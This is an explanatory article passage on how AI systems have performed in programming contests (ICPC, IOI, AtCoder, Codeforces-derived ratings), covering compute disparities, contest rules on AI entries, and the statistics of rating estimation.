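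The solution used known techniques. The minimax theorem is almost a century old, and most finalists know ternary search. Optimization specialists would also recognise Problem C as a linear program, which general methods can solve. In half an hour, the system worked out that the theorem and ternary search applied to an unfamiliar story about pipes, and wrote a program that passed every hidden test. This is strong evidence of skill at the kind of work contests require, but not of an ability to invent new mathematics.

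### Which problem took OpenAI nine submissions

OpenAI's system needed nine submissions on one problem, which Rohaninejad called the hardest but did not name. It was probably C, the only problem that the champions, St. Petersburg State, did not solve. If so, GPT-5 solved the same eleven problems as St. Petersburg State.

There are good reasons to doubt that C was the problem that took nine submissions. The human teams hardly tried it, and Gemini solved it quickly. Gemini's two failures must both have been on problems that the champions solved, since Lin and Cheng note that the best human and AI solutions together covered all twelve. Fewer human teams solved G ("Lava Moat") than any other problem except C, and B ("Blackboard Game") had the next fewest solves, so G is probably a better guess.

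The significance of GPT-5's result depends on which problem it failed to solve. If it was G, a model already on sale solved C, which no team in Baku solved, and OpenAI needed its experimental model for a problem that two student teams had solved. If it was C, GPT-5 solved only the same eleven problems as the champions, although it would have solved each on its first submission, while the champions had ten programs rejected.

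### Three years of results at the IOI

At the 2024 olympiad, OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 reasoning model adapted for the contest. It finished at the 49th percentile, near the boundary for a bronze medal. A year later, OpenAI reported that a new system had placed sixth when ranked against the 330 human contestants, well inside the range for gold. In August 2026, a system from NVIDIA scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold threshold that year was 361.12, and the human winner, whom People's Daily Online names as Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27.

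*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the NVIDIA entry in far more detail than is available for either World Finals system. The model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. NVIDIA trained it on worked solutions that another AI model, GLM-5.2, had written for problems from a collection of 22,000, covering two decades of contests. NVIDIA ran the system during the olympiad's two sessions, before the tasks were public. The system could run code locally but not use the internet, and could submit at most 50 programs per task, no more than one a minute.

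For each task, the system submitted ten programs in each of five rounds, using the scores from each round to guide the next. It wrote up to 200 candidates in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last, for a total of up to 1,800 per task. In earlier tests on the 2025 tasks, the model's answers averaged about 84,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If that average held in 2026, the system would have produced up to about 900 million tokens across the six tasks, for at most 300 submissions.

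To write that many candidate programs within the time limit, NVIDIA stored the model's numbers at lower precision. This made the model 3.7 times as fast, but its score on the 2025 olympiad with a single program per task fell from 59.4% to 52.8%.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | NVIDIA |
| System | o1-ioi | General reasoning models | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC |
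| Result against people | 49th percentile | Sixth | Above the winner |
| Adapted for contests | Yes | No | Yes |
| IOI's role | Predates its trial of AI entries | Trial of AI entries, mostly unsupervised | Did not supervise the run |

An easier problem set or a weak year of contestants could not explain AI systems' rise from the middle of the field to above the winner. The field did change. The IOI knew of eleven countries that were not taking part in 2025, and nearly 400 students competed in 2026. But the absence of some national teams would not move a system from the 49th percentile to sixth place.

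The cause of each step is harder to determine. OpenAI built both the 2024 and 2025 systems, but the later one was less specialised. Ficek and colleagues describe o1-ioi as combining extra training on code with a hand-engineered procedure for generating and choosing programs. For 2025, The Decoder reports that the models behind OpenAI's World Finals entry had already achieved gold-level results at the IOI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. That suggests a real improvement in general models, since OpenAI did better with less tailoring. The 2026 system came from a different company, NVIDIA, and combined a model trained for contests with a procedure that NVIDIA had tuned on the previous year's tasks. Its result shows that such a system can beat the best human contestant, but is not evidence of how much OpenAI's or any other general model improved that year.

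Raw scores from different years can't be compared directly. The gold threshold was 438.3 in 2025 and 77 points lower in 2026, so people found the 2026 tasks considerably harder. They were apparently not harder for NVIDIA's system, which averaged 502.0 on the 2025 tasks and 521.72 on the 2026 tasks using its standard procedure, without the changes made for the live contest. The comparison is loose because NVIDIA changed the model's training data in between, but it fits the suspicion that tasks can be hard for people and models in different ways.

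NVIDIA's system beat Xu, the human winner, by 37 points, but it could have lost on another run. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard procedure five more times on the 2026 tasks and got scores from 495.0 to 545.8, a 51-point spread that is larger than the live system's lead. The weakest of these runs would have finished just behind Xu, but the average was still above Xu's score, so the win was not a fluke. The gold medal was never in doubt, because even the weakest run was more than 130 points above the threshold.

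### A data centre against three students

NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 processors at once during the olympiad. Running all of them through both sessions would take 7,600 processor-hours, which would cost $38,000 at an assumed rental price of $5 per processor-hour. The real figure was probably lower, since 760 was the peak. Xu had one computer for the same ten hours. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say they compared systems under the same time and submission limits, not with equal resources.

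The size of the mismatch at the World Finals is unknown because Google and OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power they used. In the online discussion *DeepMind and OpenAI Win Gold at ICPC, OpenAI AKs* (to "AK" a contest is to solve every problem), one commenter asked whether the systems had used hundreds of kilowatt-hours, and whether they had reasoned well or simply searched through a huge number of programs. The commenter also asked what outside oversight there had been, given the financial pressure on the companies to do well. Another commenter argued that the systems would be less useful if they cost more than hiring a person of the same ability.

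A third commenter tried to reproduce the result by giving problem A to the ordinary version of GPT-5, which returned a placeholder with no solution after nearly eight minutes. This one failure doesn't contradict OpenAI's report, since the company may have let GPT-5 think for longer or write many programs for each problem. But it does show why "GPT-5 solved eleven problems" is an incomplete description, since it leaves out that GPT-5 used an unknown amount of computing and that a stronger model chose among its answers.

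Others in the discussion replied that, as long as nobody helped the systems, the details hardly matter, because the contest showed that a machine can do this and what is expensive now will become cheap. Later evidence supports them on cost. Ficek and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, which uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. With repeated submissions, it averaged 468 points on the 2025 olympiad, above the gold threshold. The team ran this test after the event, on tasks it had removed from its own contest training data. The result still suggests that a gold-level score no longer requires a very large model, although the smaller model also wrote hundreds of candidate solutions per task.

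The reply is right if the question is what an AI system can do in five hours, which is what most people ask. An employer or a government that wants to know whether machines can now solve such problems has little reason to care that the machine was large. But the 2025 results don't show who reasons more efficiently or what a solution costs. Penalty time also heavily favours a system that can write twelve programs at once, so Gemini's 677 minutes exaggerate its superiority over Tokyo. The number of problems solved is a fairer comparison, though the mismatch affects it too.

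A fairer match would give the students more resources and the AI system fewer. Three students with three computers would write code faster, and a larger team could have put several people on problems C and G for the whole five hours. No one has run that contest. The closest substitute is the combined result of all 139 teams, which together solved one problem fewer than OpenAI's system.

### How organisers treat AI entries

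IOI allowed companies to take part in 2025 as a "pioneer project" that it intended to formalise afterwards. According to IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025), one company competed on site, under supervision, at the same time as the students. Four others competed remotely. The olympiad's president, Sun Teck Tan, told delegates that the extent of human intervention in those four entries could not be guaranteed. The minutes do not identify which company competed on site, so they don't show how closely OpenAI's sixth-place system was supervised. IOI also asked companies to wait a week before announcing results.

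Many delegates learned about the plan late and were angry about it. The Mexican and Canadian delegations asked how much the companies were paying and got no figure. The Australian delegation was worried about claims that companies had made on social media after other competitions, and asked the IOI to enforce its publicity rules. In a straw poll the day before the contest, a solid majority were "mostly okay" with going ahead, on the understanding that this did not imply support for AI contests in future years. Tan apologised for the poor communication.

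Tan's plan for later years included formally inviting selected research teams, clearly defining official participation, and using the revenue to pay for other IOI projects. The scientific committee, which oversees the tasks, had stricter conditions. It strongly preferred that companies bring their hardware to the contest, where IOI could monitor the systems and enforce limits. It wanted AI entries to interfere as little as possible with the students' contest, with no opportunity for leaked tasks or human help. It also warned that the extra work would be worthwhile only if IOI benefited significantly.

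The on-site rule the committee prefers would also reduce the resource gap, although the committee proposed it to prevent cheating. Few companies could bring 760 data-centre processors to the contest, so the rule would limit computing power in practice. NVIDIA's 2026 result was not produced under any such rule. Its system was not an official contestant, IOI did not supervise the run, and its score did not enter the rankings. NVIDIA did use the contest's submission platform, and Ficek and colleagues plan to release the model and the software needed to repeat the procedure. Outsiders will then be able to check whether the model can reach such scores, but not whether the live run followed the rules.

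OpenAI became an IOI sponsor in 2025, after the olympiad had lost a major one, and was one of the two top-level sponsors of that year's ICPC World Finals, according to a commenter in the online discussion pykello, *ICPC 2025 World Finals Results*. There is no sign that sponsorship affected the automatic judging, but a contest that depends on AI companies for money is in a weak position to demand that they disclose the computing they used or submit to inspection. ICPC's executive director, Bill Poucher, publicly congratulated Google on its result in the same announcement that explained how little of the system ICPC had validated.

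In a welcome note in the World Finals brochure, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who finished second at the World Finals as a student, predicted that AI would "eventually" solve even the hardest contest problems yet seen. OpenAI's system solved every problem at that same event. The note gave no date, so it can't count as an accurate forecast, but anyone who took "eventually" to mean years would have been badly wrong.

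ICPC has not held a World Finals since the 2025 contest in Baku. Zawya reported that the 50th edition would take place in Dubai from 15 to 20 November 2026, with Google and OpenAI again among the sponsors. ICPC now lists it for 4 to 9 April 2027, so Baku remains the latest direct comparison between AI systems and World Finals teams. A system that solved every problem in 2025 cannot improve on that score in Dubai, and if several AI entries solve every problem, their results will differ only in penalty time and rejected programs.

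## AI systems in AtCoder's algorithm and heuristic contests

AtCoder's heuristic contests consist of optimization problems and have no maximum score, unlike the contest in Baku, where OpenAI got full marks. An OpenAI system came second in the heuristic world final in July 2025. A year later, OpenAI won both the heuristic and the algorithm finals.

### How a heuristic contest works

On 14 December 2025, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 gave entrants four hours to write a program for planning apple production, a task called "Apple Incremental Game". The task's author, itigo, explains the rules in a set of slides, *AHC 058 解説* (2025). There are ten types of machine, each with four levels. Level 0 machines produce apples, level 1 machines produce level 0 machines, and so on up to level 3. On each of 500 turns, the program can spend apples to strengthen one machine, and some machines take far more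 apples to strengthen than others. The aim is to finish with as many apples as possible.

Timing matters a great deal. Suppose, ignoring costs, that a player must choose between a machine that makes one apple per turn and a machine that makes one new apple machine per turn. With ten turns left, the first yields 10 apples and the second yields 45, because the new apple machines run for nine turns, eight turns and so on down to zero. With two turns left, the first yields 2 apples and the second only 1.

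In the real game, the program can buy one of 40 machines or nothing at each step, so there are up to 41^500 possible plans, a number with more than 800 digits. Most are unaffordable, but far too many remain for a program to check them all.

A common method for such problems is simulated annealing. The program starts with any workable plan and repeatedly makes small changes to it, such as adding, deleting or swapping a purchase. If a change raises the score, the program keeps it. If a change lowers the score by d, the program keeps it with probability

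$$P(\text{keep}) = e^{-d/T}$$

T, called the temperature, starts high and falls as time runs out. A change that lowers the score by 10 points has a 37% chance of being accepted when T is 10, but less than a 1% chance when T is 2. So the program can accept some losses early in the search to escape a mediocre plan, and later it accepts almost only improvements.

In the apple game, annealing worked well for choosing when to buy a machine but poorly for choosing which type to concentrate on. Switching to an expensive, more productive type means changing many purchases together, and changing only one usually makes the plan worse. Itigo's slides compare annealing with other approaches, including beam search, which extends thousands of partial plans side by side and keeps the most promising.

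| Method | Score | Place it would have earned |
|---|---|---|
| Simple greedy rule (buy whatever looks best now) | 454,913,997 | 680th |
| Simulated annealing | 828,003,211 | 46th |
| Stronger greedy rule that tries each type as the main investment | 831,401,060 | 31st |
| Stronger greedy rule, then annealing | 843,057,477 | 12th |
| Beam search | 844,045,589 | 10th |
| Beam search, then annealing | 846,332,397 | 5th |

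All six programs produce valid plans, so a judge that only marked answers correct or incorrect could not separate them. A heuristic contest measures how far an entrant can improve a working program. Contestants repeatedly test ideas and decide whether to refine or drop them, and the program is never finished. Score gains shrink as they go, but small gains can still affect the ranking. The best method in the table scored only 2.2% more than plain annealing but ranked 41 places higher.

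### Dębiak's win in 2025

AtCoder invited twelve of the world's best heuristic programmers to its 2025 final in Tokyo and let an OpenAI system compete alongside them. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) lists one task, "Group Commands and Wall Planning", and a ten-hour contest on 16 July. Entrants could resubmit without penalty but had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, which limited each to about 120.

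Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, won the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals with 1,812,272,558,909 points. OpenAI's system came second with 1,654,675,725,406, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). Dębiak's score was about 9.5% higher. The system ran for the full ten hours without human help. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, it started strongly, briefly lost the lead and caught up before Dębiak overtook it near the end. OpenAI sponsored the contest and did not say which model it had used. Heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes the model as specially adapted and adds that Dębiak used to work at OpenAI.

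The placings alone are weak evidence for either side, because any one of thirteen equally good entrants would have had a 15% chance of finishing in the top two. The system's long time in the lead is better evidence that it belonged among the finalists. The result doesn't show whether Dębiak would have won again on a different task.

### ALE-Agent's win in December 2025

Five months later, an AI system called ALE-Agent won the apple contest, finishing ahead of all 804 human entrants. AtCoder had given the system's owner, the Japanese company Sakana AI, special permission to enter it in live heuristic contests. ALE-Agent's run cost about $1,300, most of which paid for 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 calls a minute for four hours.

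ALE-Agent used these models to write many programs in parallel. It tested them, summarised what the results suggested and used those summaries to guide the next batch. It submitted nothing for the first two hours of the contest, then went straight into first place. After competing closely with a contestant called yosupo, it regained the lead at about two and a half hours and kept it.

Its winning program built a plan with a greedy rule and then improved it by annealing. The greedy rule assigned a value, which Sakana AI calls "virtual power", to machines that weren't running yet. The annealing stage made the usual small changes but could also rebuild large parts of the plan in one move. These large moves address the weakness that itigo described, since they can replace many purchases at once and switch the plan to another type of machine.

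Sakana AI says the system discovered a novel algorithm that beat the intended solution. The algorithm scored higher than the best method of the problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide (itigo), but the idea behind it, making large moves, was not unique. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees heuristic contests at AtCoder, said yosupo's program made them too. Nochide had expected the problem to be hard for language models and was "stunned" by the result. He still thought people had done better on the greedy part, and attributed the win to an overwhelming number of trials combined with the models' reasoning.

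ALE-Agent beat the best human by less than 0.1%, scoring 848,373,282 points to 847,674,723, according to *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)* on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. The page also lists two later results with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. A method called TTT-Discover used the model to score 848,414,228, slightly above ALE-Agent. The best of 25,600 programs from the same model scored only 772,429,752, well below itigo's plain annealing.

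ALE-Agent's other results were good but less impressive. In May 2025 it came 21st in a field of more than 1,000, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. Before the win, it placed between 8th and 53rd, as reported in CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026). Sakana AI calculated its overall rating as 2592, which would put it 66th among active users. All twelve people in the 2026 final had higher ratings, from 2904 to 3332, according to the profiles in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists*.

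First place and 66th place are compatible because a strong but inconsistent entrant will occasionally win if it enters enough contests. An entrant with a 5% chance of winning each contest has about a 40% chance of winning at least one in ten. The win shows that ALE-Agent could beat every other entrant on a suitable four-hour task, but its rating better predicts how it would have done in the next contest.

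### ALE-Bench

Testing a system on many past contests reduces the role of luck. Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) collected 40 AtCoder heuristic problems for this purpose in *ALE-Bench*. The team came from Sakana AI and AtCoder and included Iwata. Their software reproduces contest conditions. A system can read the problem, run its code, see the score, look at a picture of its solution and revise it until time runs out. The benchmark then ranks the final program against the original human entries and converts its place into a "performance" number, usually between 0 and 3500.

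In the first test, models had to write one working program per problem, with a few retries if the code failed to run. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average performance of 1044, below the human average of 1260. In the second test, four models had four hours to improve their programs using test scores. Each model's average rose by more than 400 points, and o4-mini reached 1520, better than about 78% of human contestants.

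On AtCoder's own rating scale, o4-mini looked even stronger, in the top 12%. Imajuku and colleagues advise against using that scale for AI systems because it rewards high results and barely penalises low ones, a design meant to encourage people to enter often and take risks. o4-mini was less consistent than people with similar ratings. It reached a performance of 2400 on 5% of problems, slightly more often than they did, but reached 1600 on only 32.5%, compared with their 56.2%. The same bias probably makes ALE-Agent's 66th place look better than it should, although a short contest record lowers a rating.

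AI systems also did better in short contests, which last about four hours, than in long ones, which last one or two weeks. An early ALE-Agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 2285 on the short problems in a ten-problem subset and 1474 on the long ones. The long problems put it at a disadvantage, because it had only four hours for each while the people in those contests had a week or more. But Imajuku and colleagues point out that the system wrote around 1,000 programs per problem, many more than a person could write even in a long contest. Writing many programs helps most when a standard method such as annealing works well and only needs tuning.

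The basic version of ALE-Agent averaged 1167 on the subset, and adding expert advice about standard techniques raised that to 1264. Adding a broader search, which developed many candidate programs at once, raised it to 1879 and increased the cost from about $11 to $100 per problem.

Old problems may have appeared in the models' training data, but the researchers found no notable change in performance around the training cutoff dates. An AtCoder organiser also read the twelve best programs from the four-hour test and found no sign of copying from human entries.

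All these scores come from models that were current in early 2025, so they are now mainly useful as a baseline. Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench* page tracks newer entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard, and later live contests show how much the systems have improved.

### Both finals in July 2026

At the 2026 World Tour Finals in Tokyo, OpenAI's systems competed against twelve people in each division. The heuristic final had one problem and ran over two days. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, entrants could not submit between 22:00 and 08:00, and the final ranking used a separate set of inputs. AtCoder offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the AI and came first.

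Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won easily, even though the organisers had picked a problem meant to favour people. Dębiak estimated that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. The two-day format might help a system that can work overnight. Most finalists who answered AtCoder's question about sleep said they got six to ten hours.

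The algorithm final took place the next day and had five problems with checkable answers. It lasted 420 minutes, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*, the page for the public version of the contest. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* lists 300 minutes for the 2025 final.

OpenAI's system solved every problem and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that no human solved problems C or E. Given the point values below, the best human's score must have come from A, B and D.

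| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved quickly | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved quickly | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Solved quickly | Not solved |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Solved last, more than three hours in | Not solved |
| Total | 8,300 | 8,300 | 4,300 |

The order of difficulty was different for the system and the human finalists. None of the twelve finalists solved problem C, but the system solved it quickly. The system took about three hours to solve problem D, which at least one person also solved.

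Borys Minaiev, an ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, described the system on the contest's livestream. It combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small harness that let it use more computing power while it worked on a problem, and it had no internet access. In tests on earlier contests, it had usually solved every problem in under an hour. Minaiev said problems D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen, and that six months earlier OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems in the contest.

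OpenAI sponsored the 2026 finals, as it had the 2025 finals, but AtCoder set the problems, and automatic tests scored the algorithm division.

### Luck, small fields and large margins

A single heuristic task is a small sample of what contestants might face. A task that suits annealing favours a system that can tune thousands of programs, while another might depend on an observation that only one finalist makes. If thirteen entrants were equally good, each would have a one in thirteen chance of winning one contest and about a 0.6% chance of winning two, assuming independent results. OpenAI's two wins in 2026 are therefore much stronger evidence of ability than its second place in 2025, even before considering the margins.

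AtCoder's twelve heuristic finalists for 2026 ranked from 2nd to 13th in the qualifying table. Dębiak, the only person to beat OpenAI's system in 2025, was not among them. Given his own estimate of the gap, another strong finalist probably would not have changed the result, but the contest did not test that directly.

Margins are still informative after an AI has won, but percentages can mislead. Dębiak's 9.5% lead in 2025 and ALE-Agent's lead of less than 0.1% aren't directly comparable because they come from different tasks with different scoring formulas. If a contest awarded 100 points each time the apple harvest doubled, a program with 5,100 points would have twice as many apples as one with 5,000, but a score only 2% higher. Time, as in Dębiak's "few more days", is a more useful measure because it relates the gap to human work. Organisers could measure it by letting the finalists continue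 after the contest and recording when they caught up.

Researchers can also use raw heuristic scores to compare AI systems on the same task without human entries. ALE-Bench's performance number is less suited to that because it depends on a program's rank among human entries. A program that narrowly beats all of them gets the same rank as one that beats them by a wide margin.

Algorithm contests can measure less further improvement once a system gets a full score, but the three hours OpenAI's system spent on problem D show that some contest problems could still delay it and that it could make progress after hours of failure. Dębiak saw such late progress as a change from earlier systems, which either found a solution quickly or made no progress. To compare those three hours with a person's or another company's system's, evaluators would need to know how much computing OpenAI's system used.

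### Contests after the AI wins

AtCoder has begun to separate human and AI performance. Its heuristic contests used to let people consult generative AI for ideas and code, as long as they didn't automate the cycle of testing and improvement. Some of the 804 people who lost to ALE-Agent may therefore have had help from similar models. According to AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026), the rule had become hard to apply by July 2026 because some ordinary chat services had started to run that cycle even when users hadn't asked for it.

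AtCoder banned most generative AI from short heuristic contests from 29 August 2026, with exceptions for translation and simple code completion. The main reasons given in AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) are that contestants' own thinking was having less effect on the results and that people who could afford better AI plans had an advantage. For long contests, AtCoder plans a human-only division and a division where people may use AI. AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026) proposes that both divisions attempt the same problem and appear in the same standings. Comparing the divisions would show how much AI helps contestants in practice, although the people who chose each one might differ in skill. The proposal excludes purpose-built systems such as ALE-Agent from both divisions.

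The ICFP Programming Contest, an annual 72-hour event linked to a functional programming conference, tried to change the task instead. Nolen Royalty, one of the 2026 organisers, wrote in *I'm running a programming contest* (Royalty, 2026) that it would be unsatisfying if the winning strategy were to leave an unmonitored agent running for three days. Royalty's proposed answer was a new language called "littleman". Its programs are two-dimensional drawings in which small figures walk over instructions to carry them out and exchange data through pipes. Because the language was new, models had no existing littleman programs to learn from, and writing it required spatial reasoning.

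Royalty published that account an hour after the contest began on 24 July, so it is evidence of the organisers' aim but not of whether they achieved it. A fair test would compare at least one strong agent working unattended with teams whose members guided their agents. The 2025 winners, Team Unagi, had guided theirs. *ShinkaEvolve in Action* (Akiba, 2025) describes how the team wrote its own solution and then used an AI system to make the code perform better. A similar win in 2026 would have been consistent with Royalty's aim, which was to stop agents from winning without people rather than to keep AI out.

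## Ratings estimated from Codeforces contests

Most AI models never enter a live contest. Developers usually take Codeforces rounds that have already finished, work out where a model would have placed among the people who entered, and convert that placing into a rating. These estimates rose from 1238 for DeepMind's AlphaCode in 2022 to 3455 for a Google model in February 2026. But the companies chose different contests, allowed different numbers of attempts and treated speed differently, so a gap between two ratings can come from differences in the tests as well as in the models.

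### Placing a model among the human contestants

Researchers start by giving the model every problem in a past round and running its programs through a judge. They score the results under the round's own rules, including penalties for rejected attempts, and insert the model into the human standings. They then look for the rating r at which the Elo formula predicts as many people above the model as there really were. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Solvita*, a paper about a team of coding agents, write this condition as

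$$m - 1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r - R_i)/400}}$$

where m is the model's rank, n is the number of people and R_i is the rating of person i. Each term on the right is one person's chance of finishing above a contestant rated r. Raising r makes every term smaller, so at most one value of r can fit, and a program finds it by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

Suppose four people rated 3000, 2600, 2200 and 1800 entered a round. The table gives each person's chance of finishing above a model, for two trial ratings of the model.

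| Person's rating | Chance of beating a model rated 2400 | Chance of beating a model rated 2815 |
|---|---|---|
| 3000 | 0.969 | 0.744 |
| 2600 | 0.760 | 0.225 |
| 2200 | 0.240 | 0.028 |
| 1800 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| Expected number above | 2.000 | 1.000 |

The model's rating is exactly 2400 if two people finished above it, about 2815 if one did, and about 1985 if three did.

If nobody finished above the model, the equation has no finite solution. The expected number of people above it falls from 0.10 at a rating of 3400 to 0.0035 at 4000 but never reaches zero. The result shows that the model beat this field but not by how much. If the model finishes last, there is also no finite solution, because no rating is low enough.

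Software still has to return a rating for a first place. Li and colleagues suggest searching between −500 and 5000, which would give a rating of about 5000. If a model were rated 3000 in each of nine rounds and won the tenth, its average would be 3200. With an upper limit of 4000, the average would be 3100.

Quan and colleagues' equation for CodeElo has m on the left side instead of m − 1. This gives first place a finite rating, but it counts one more person above the model than there was. In the four-person field, a winner would get 2815 and a runner-up 2400. The extra person hardly changes the rating in the middle of a round with thousands of entrants, but can change it a lot near the top.

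### Ratings from problem difficulty

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, uses another method, which doesn't need contest standings. It treats each problem as an opponent rated at the problem's Codeforces difficulty, then finds the rating that best explains the AI model's successes and failures. This calculation is the Rasch model in Elo units. The paper presents the result as directly comparable with the ratings of human contestants.

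When a model gets one attempt at each problem on a fixed list, its best-fitting rating is the one at which the expected number of solves equals the actual number. A model that solves two of three problems rated 2000, 2400 and 2800 gets a rating of about 2614, whichever two it solves. The method therefore corrects for the difficulty of the whole list but gives no extra credit for solving the harder problems on it. Codeforces standings do, because harder problems are normally worth more points.

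A model that solves every problem has no finite rating, so researchers add a prior, an assumption about which ratings are likely before they see the results. Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*. It subtracts more from a candidate rating's score the further that rating is from the prior's centre. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), which tests a way of choosing among parallel solutions, used a bell curve centred on 3100 with a standard deviation of 500 as its prior. The centre was loosely based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's published rating.

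A prior affects a model's estimated rating most when the model solves every problem. If a model solved ten out of ten problems rated 3000, the prior in *OpenDeepThink* would give it a rating of about 3580. Lowering the prior's centre to 2100 would give 3400. Keeping the original centre but doubling the standard deviation would give 3770, which is 370 points higher.

*OpenDeepThink* also reports 95% confidence intervals, computed by randomly resampling its problems 1,000 times and refitting the rating each time. These intervals reflect chance in which problems the test included, but not uncertainty about the prior, because every refit uses the same one.

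### From AlphaCode to o3

AlphaCode was the first system to reach the level of ordinary contestants. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind tested it on ten rounds from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants, and submitted up to ten programs per problem to Codeforces. On average, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle of the field. Its rank ranged from the top 20.9% in its best round to the top 73.9% in its worst.

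These placings include an estimate of AlphaCode's speed, which would depend on how many processors it had. It would have averaged in the top 48.4% with the smallest possible time penalties and the top 77.2% with the largest. DeepMind estimated its rating as 1238, within the top 28% of users who had competed in the previous six months. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the 54.3%, because a regular contestant is counted many times across ten rounds but only once in a list of users. If regulars are stronger than occasional entrants, the typical opponent in a round is stronger than the typical user.

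AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems and reached the 85th percentile, as OpenAI recounts in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI's own series covers several generations of models:

| System | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 |
| o1-preview | 1258 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, without its special selection procedure | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2214 |
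| o3, early version | 2724 |

OpenAI estimated o3's rating from twelve rounds held from December 2023 to August 2024, all at Division 1 level or open to both top divisions. The model wrote 1,162 programs per problem, and a learned scoring function chose up to ten to submit. OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts, rather than using its real speed, because a model can work on every problem at once. OpenAI then chose the rating that made o3's ranks in the twelve rounds most likely.

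This is a fairly careful procedure. OpenAI checked that it recovered the known ratings of human contestants, and says that counting the model's real speed on a large cluster would have produced a higher rating. But o3 had an advantage over people because it could try again after failing the full set of tests, whereas they see only the results of preliminary tests during a round. OpenAI expected this to have little effect, since preliminary tests in Division 1 usually catch most faulty programs.

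The estimate put o3 among the top 200 active contestants, though the best people still solved more problems. o3's pattern of successes was unlike a person's. It wrote 138 correct programs out of 1,162 for a problem rated 3300, but only one correct program for a problem rated 2000. By the Elo formula, a person rated 2724 would have about a 4% chance of solving the first problem and a 98% chance of solving the second. Such reversals are a particular concern for ratings based on problem difficulty, because that method assumes models and people find the same problems hard.

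OpenAI's figures are better evidence of progress than a comparison between AlphaCode and o3, because one company tested successive systems on similar contests. But they still don't separate improvements in the models from the effect of choosing among many programs. The o1-ioi results show that this selection alone can add 407 points to a rating, and o3 also benefited from it.

### CodeElo and the real judge

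A judge that accepts faulty programs overstates a model's ability. Quan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4% of the programs that pass every test in CodeContests, an earlier collection of problems, could still be wrong and about 42% could be too slow. CodeElo avoids this problem by submitting programs to Codeforces, where they run on the same tests and processors as human contestants' programs. DeepMind had already submitted AlphaCode's programs to the site, but CodeElo turned the practice into a standard test and applied it to 33 models.

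CodeElo allows eight attempts per problem, partly to limit the load on Codeforces. It assumes that a model submits within the first minute, so the model loses points for failed attempts but not for time. This rule is more generous than OpenAI's. In the first results, o1-mini had the highest rating at 1578, and QwQ-32B-Preview was second at 1261. No other model was rated above 710.

The choice of programming language also affected ratings. When free to choose, nearly all the models wrote Python more than 95% of the time, while about 80% of a sample of human submissions were in C++. Several popular models earned higher ratings when told to use C++, which runs faster, so CodeElo requires it.

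A typical model's rating was very noisy, with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points from one round to the next, because solving one more problem could move the model past a large share of the contestants. Averaging over 54 rounds reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points.

Quan and colleagues compare this average with the rating of a live Codeforces account, which they describe as moving halfway towards each new result. They state that the variance of the account's rating would settle at the variance of a single round, but their update rule gives one third of that. If a single round has a standard deviation of 400 points, the account's rating would have a standard deviation of about 230, which is still much larger than that of the average over 54 rounds.

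CodeElo's choice of contests may bias its ratings, and averaging can't remove a bias that affects every round. Quan and colleagues left out Division 1 rounds because most of the models could not solve even the easiest problems in them. In the remaining rounds, o1-mini's estimated rating was 1197 in those open to both Divisions 1 and 2, and 1906 in Division 3. A person with a stable rating should get about the same estimate from either kind of round, but o1-mini did not, so its overall rating of 1578 depends partly on how many rounds of each kind the benchmark contains.

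### The ratings reported in 2026

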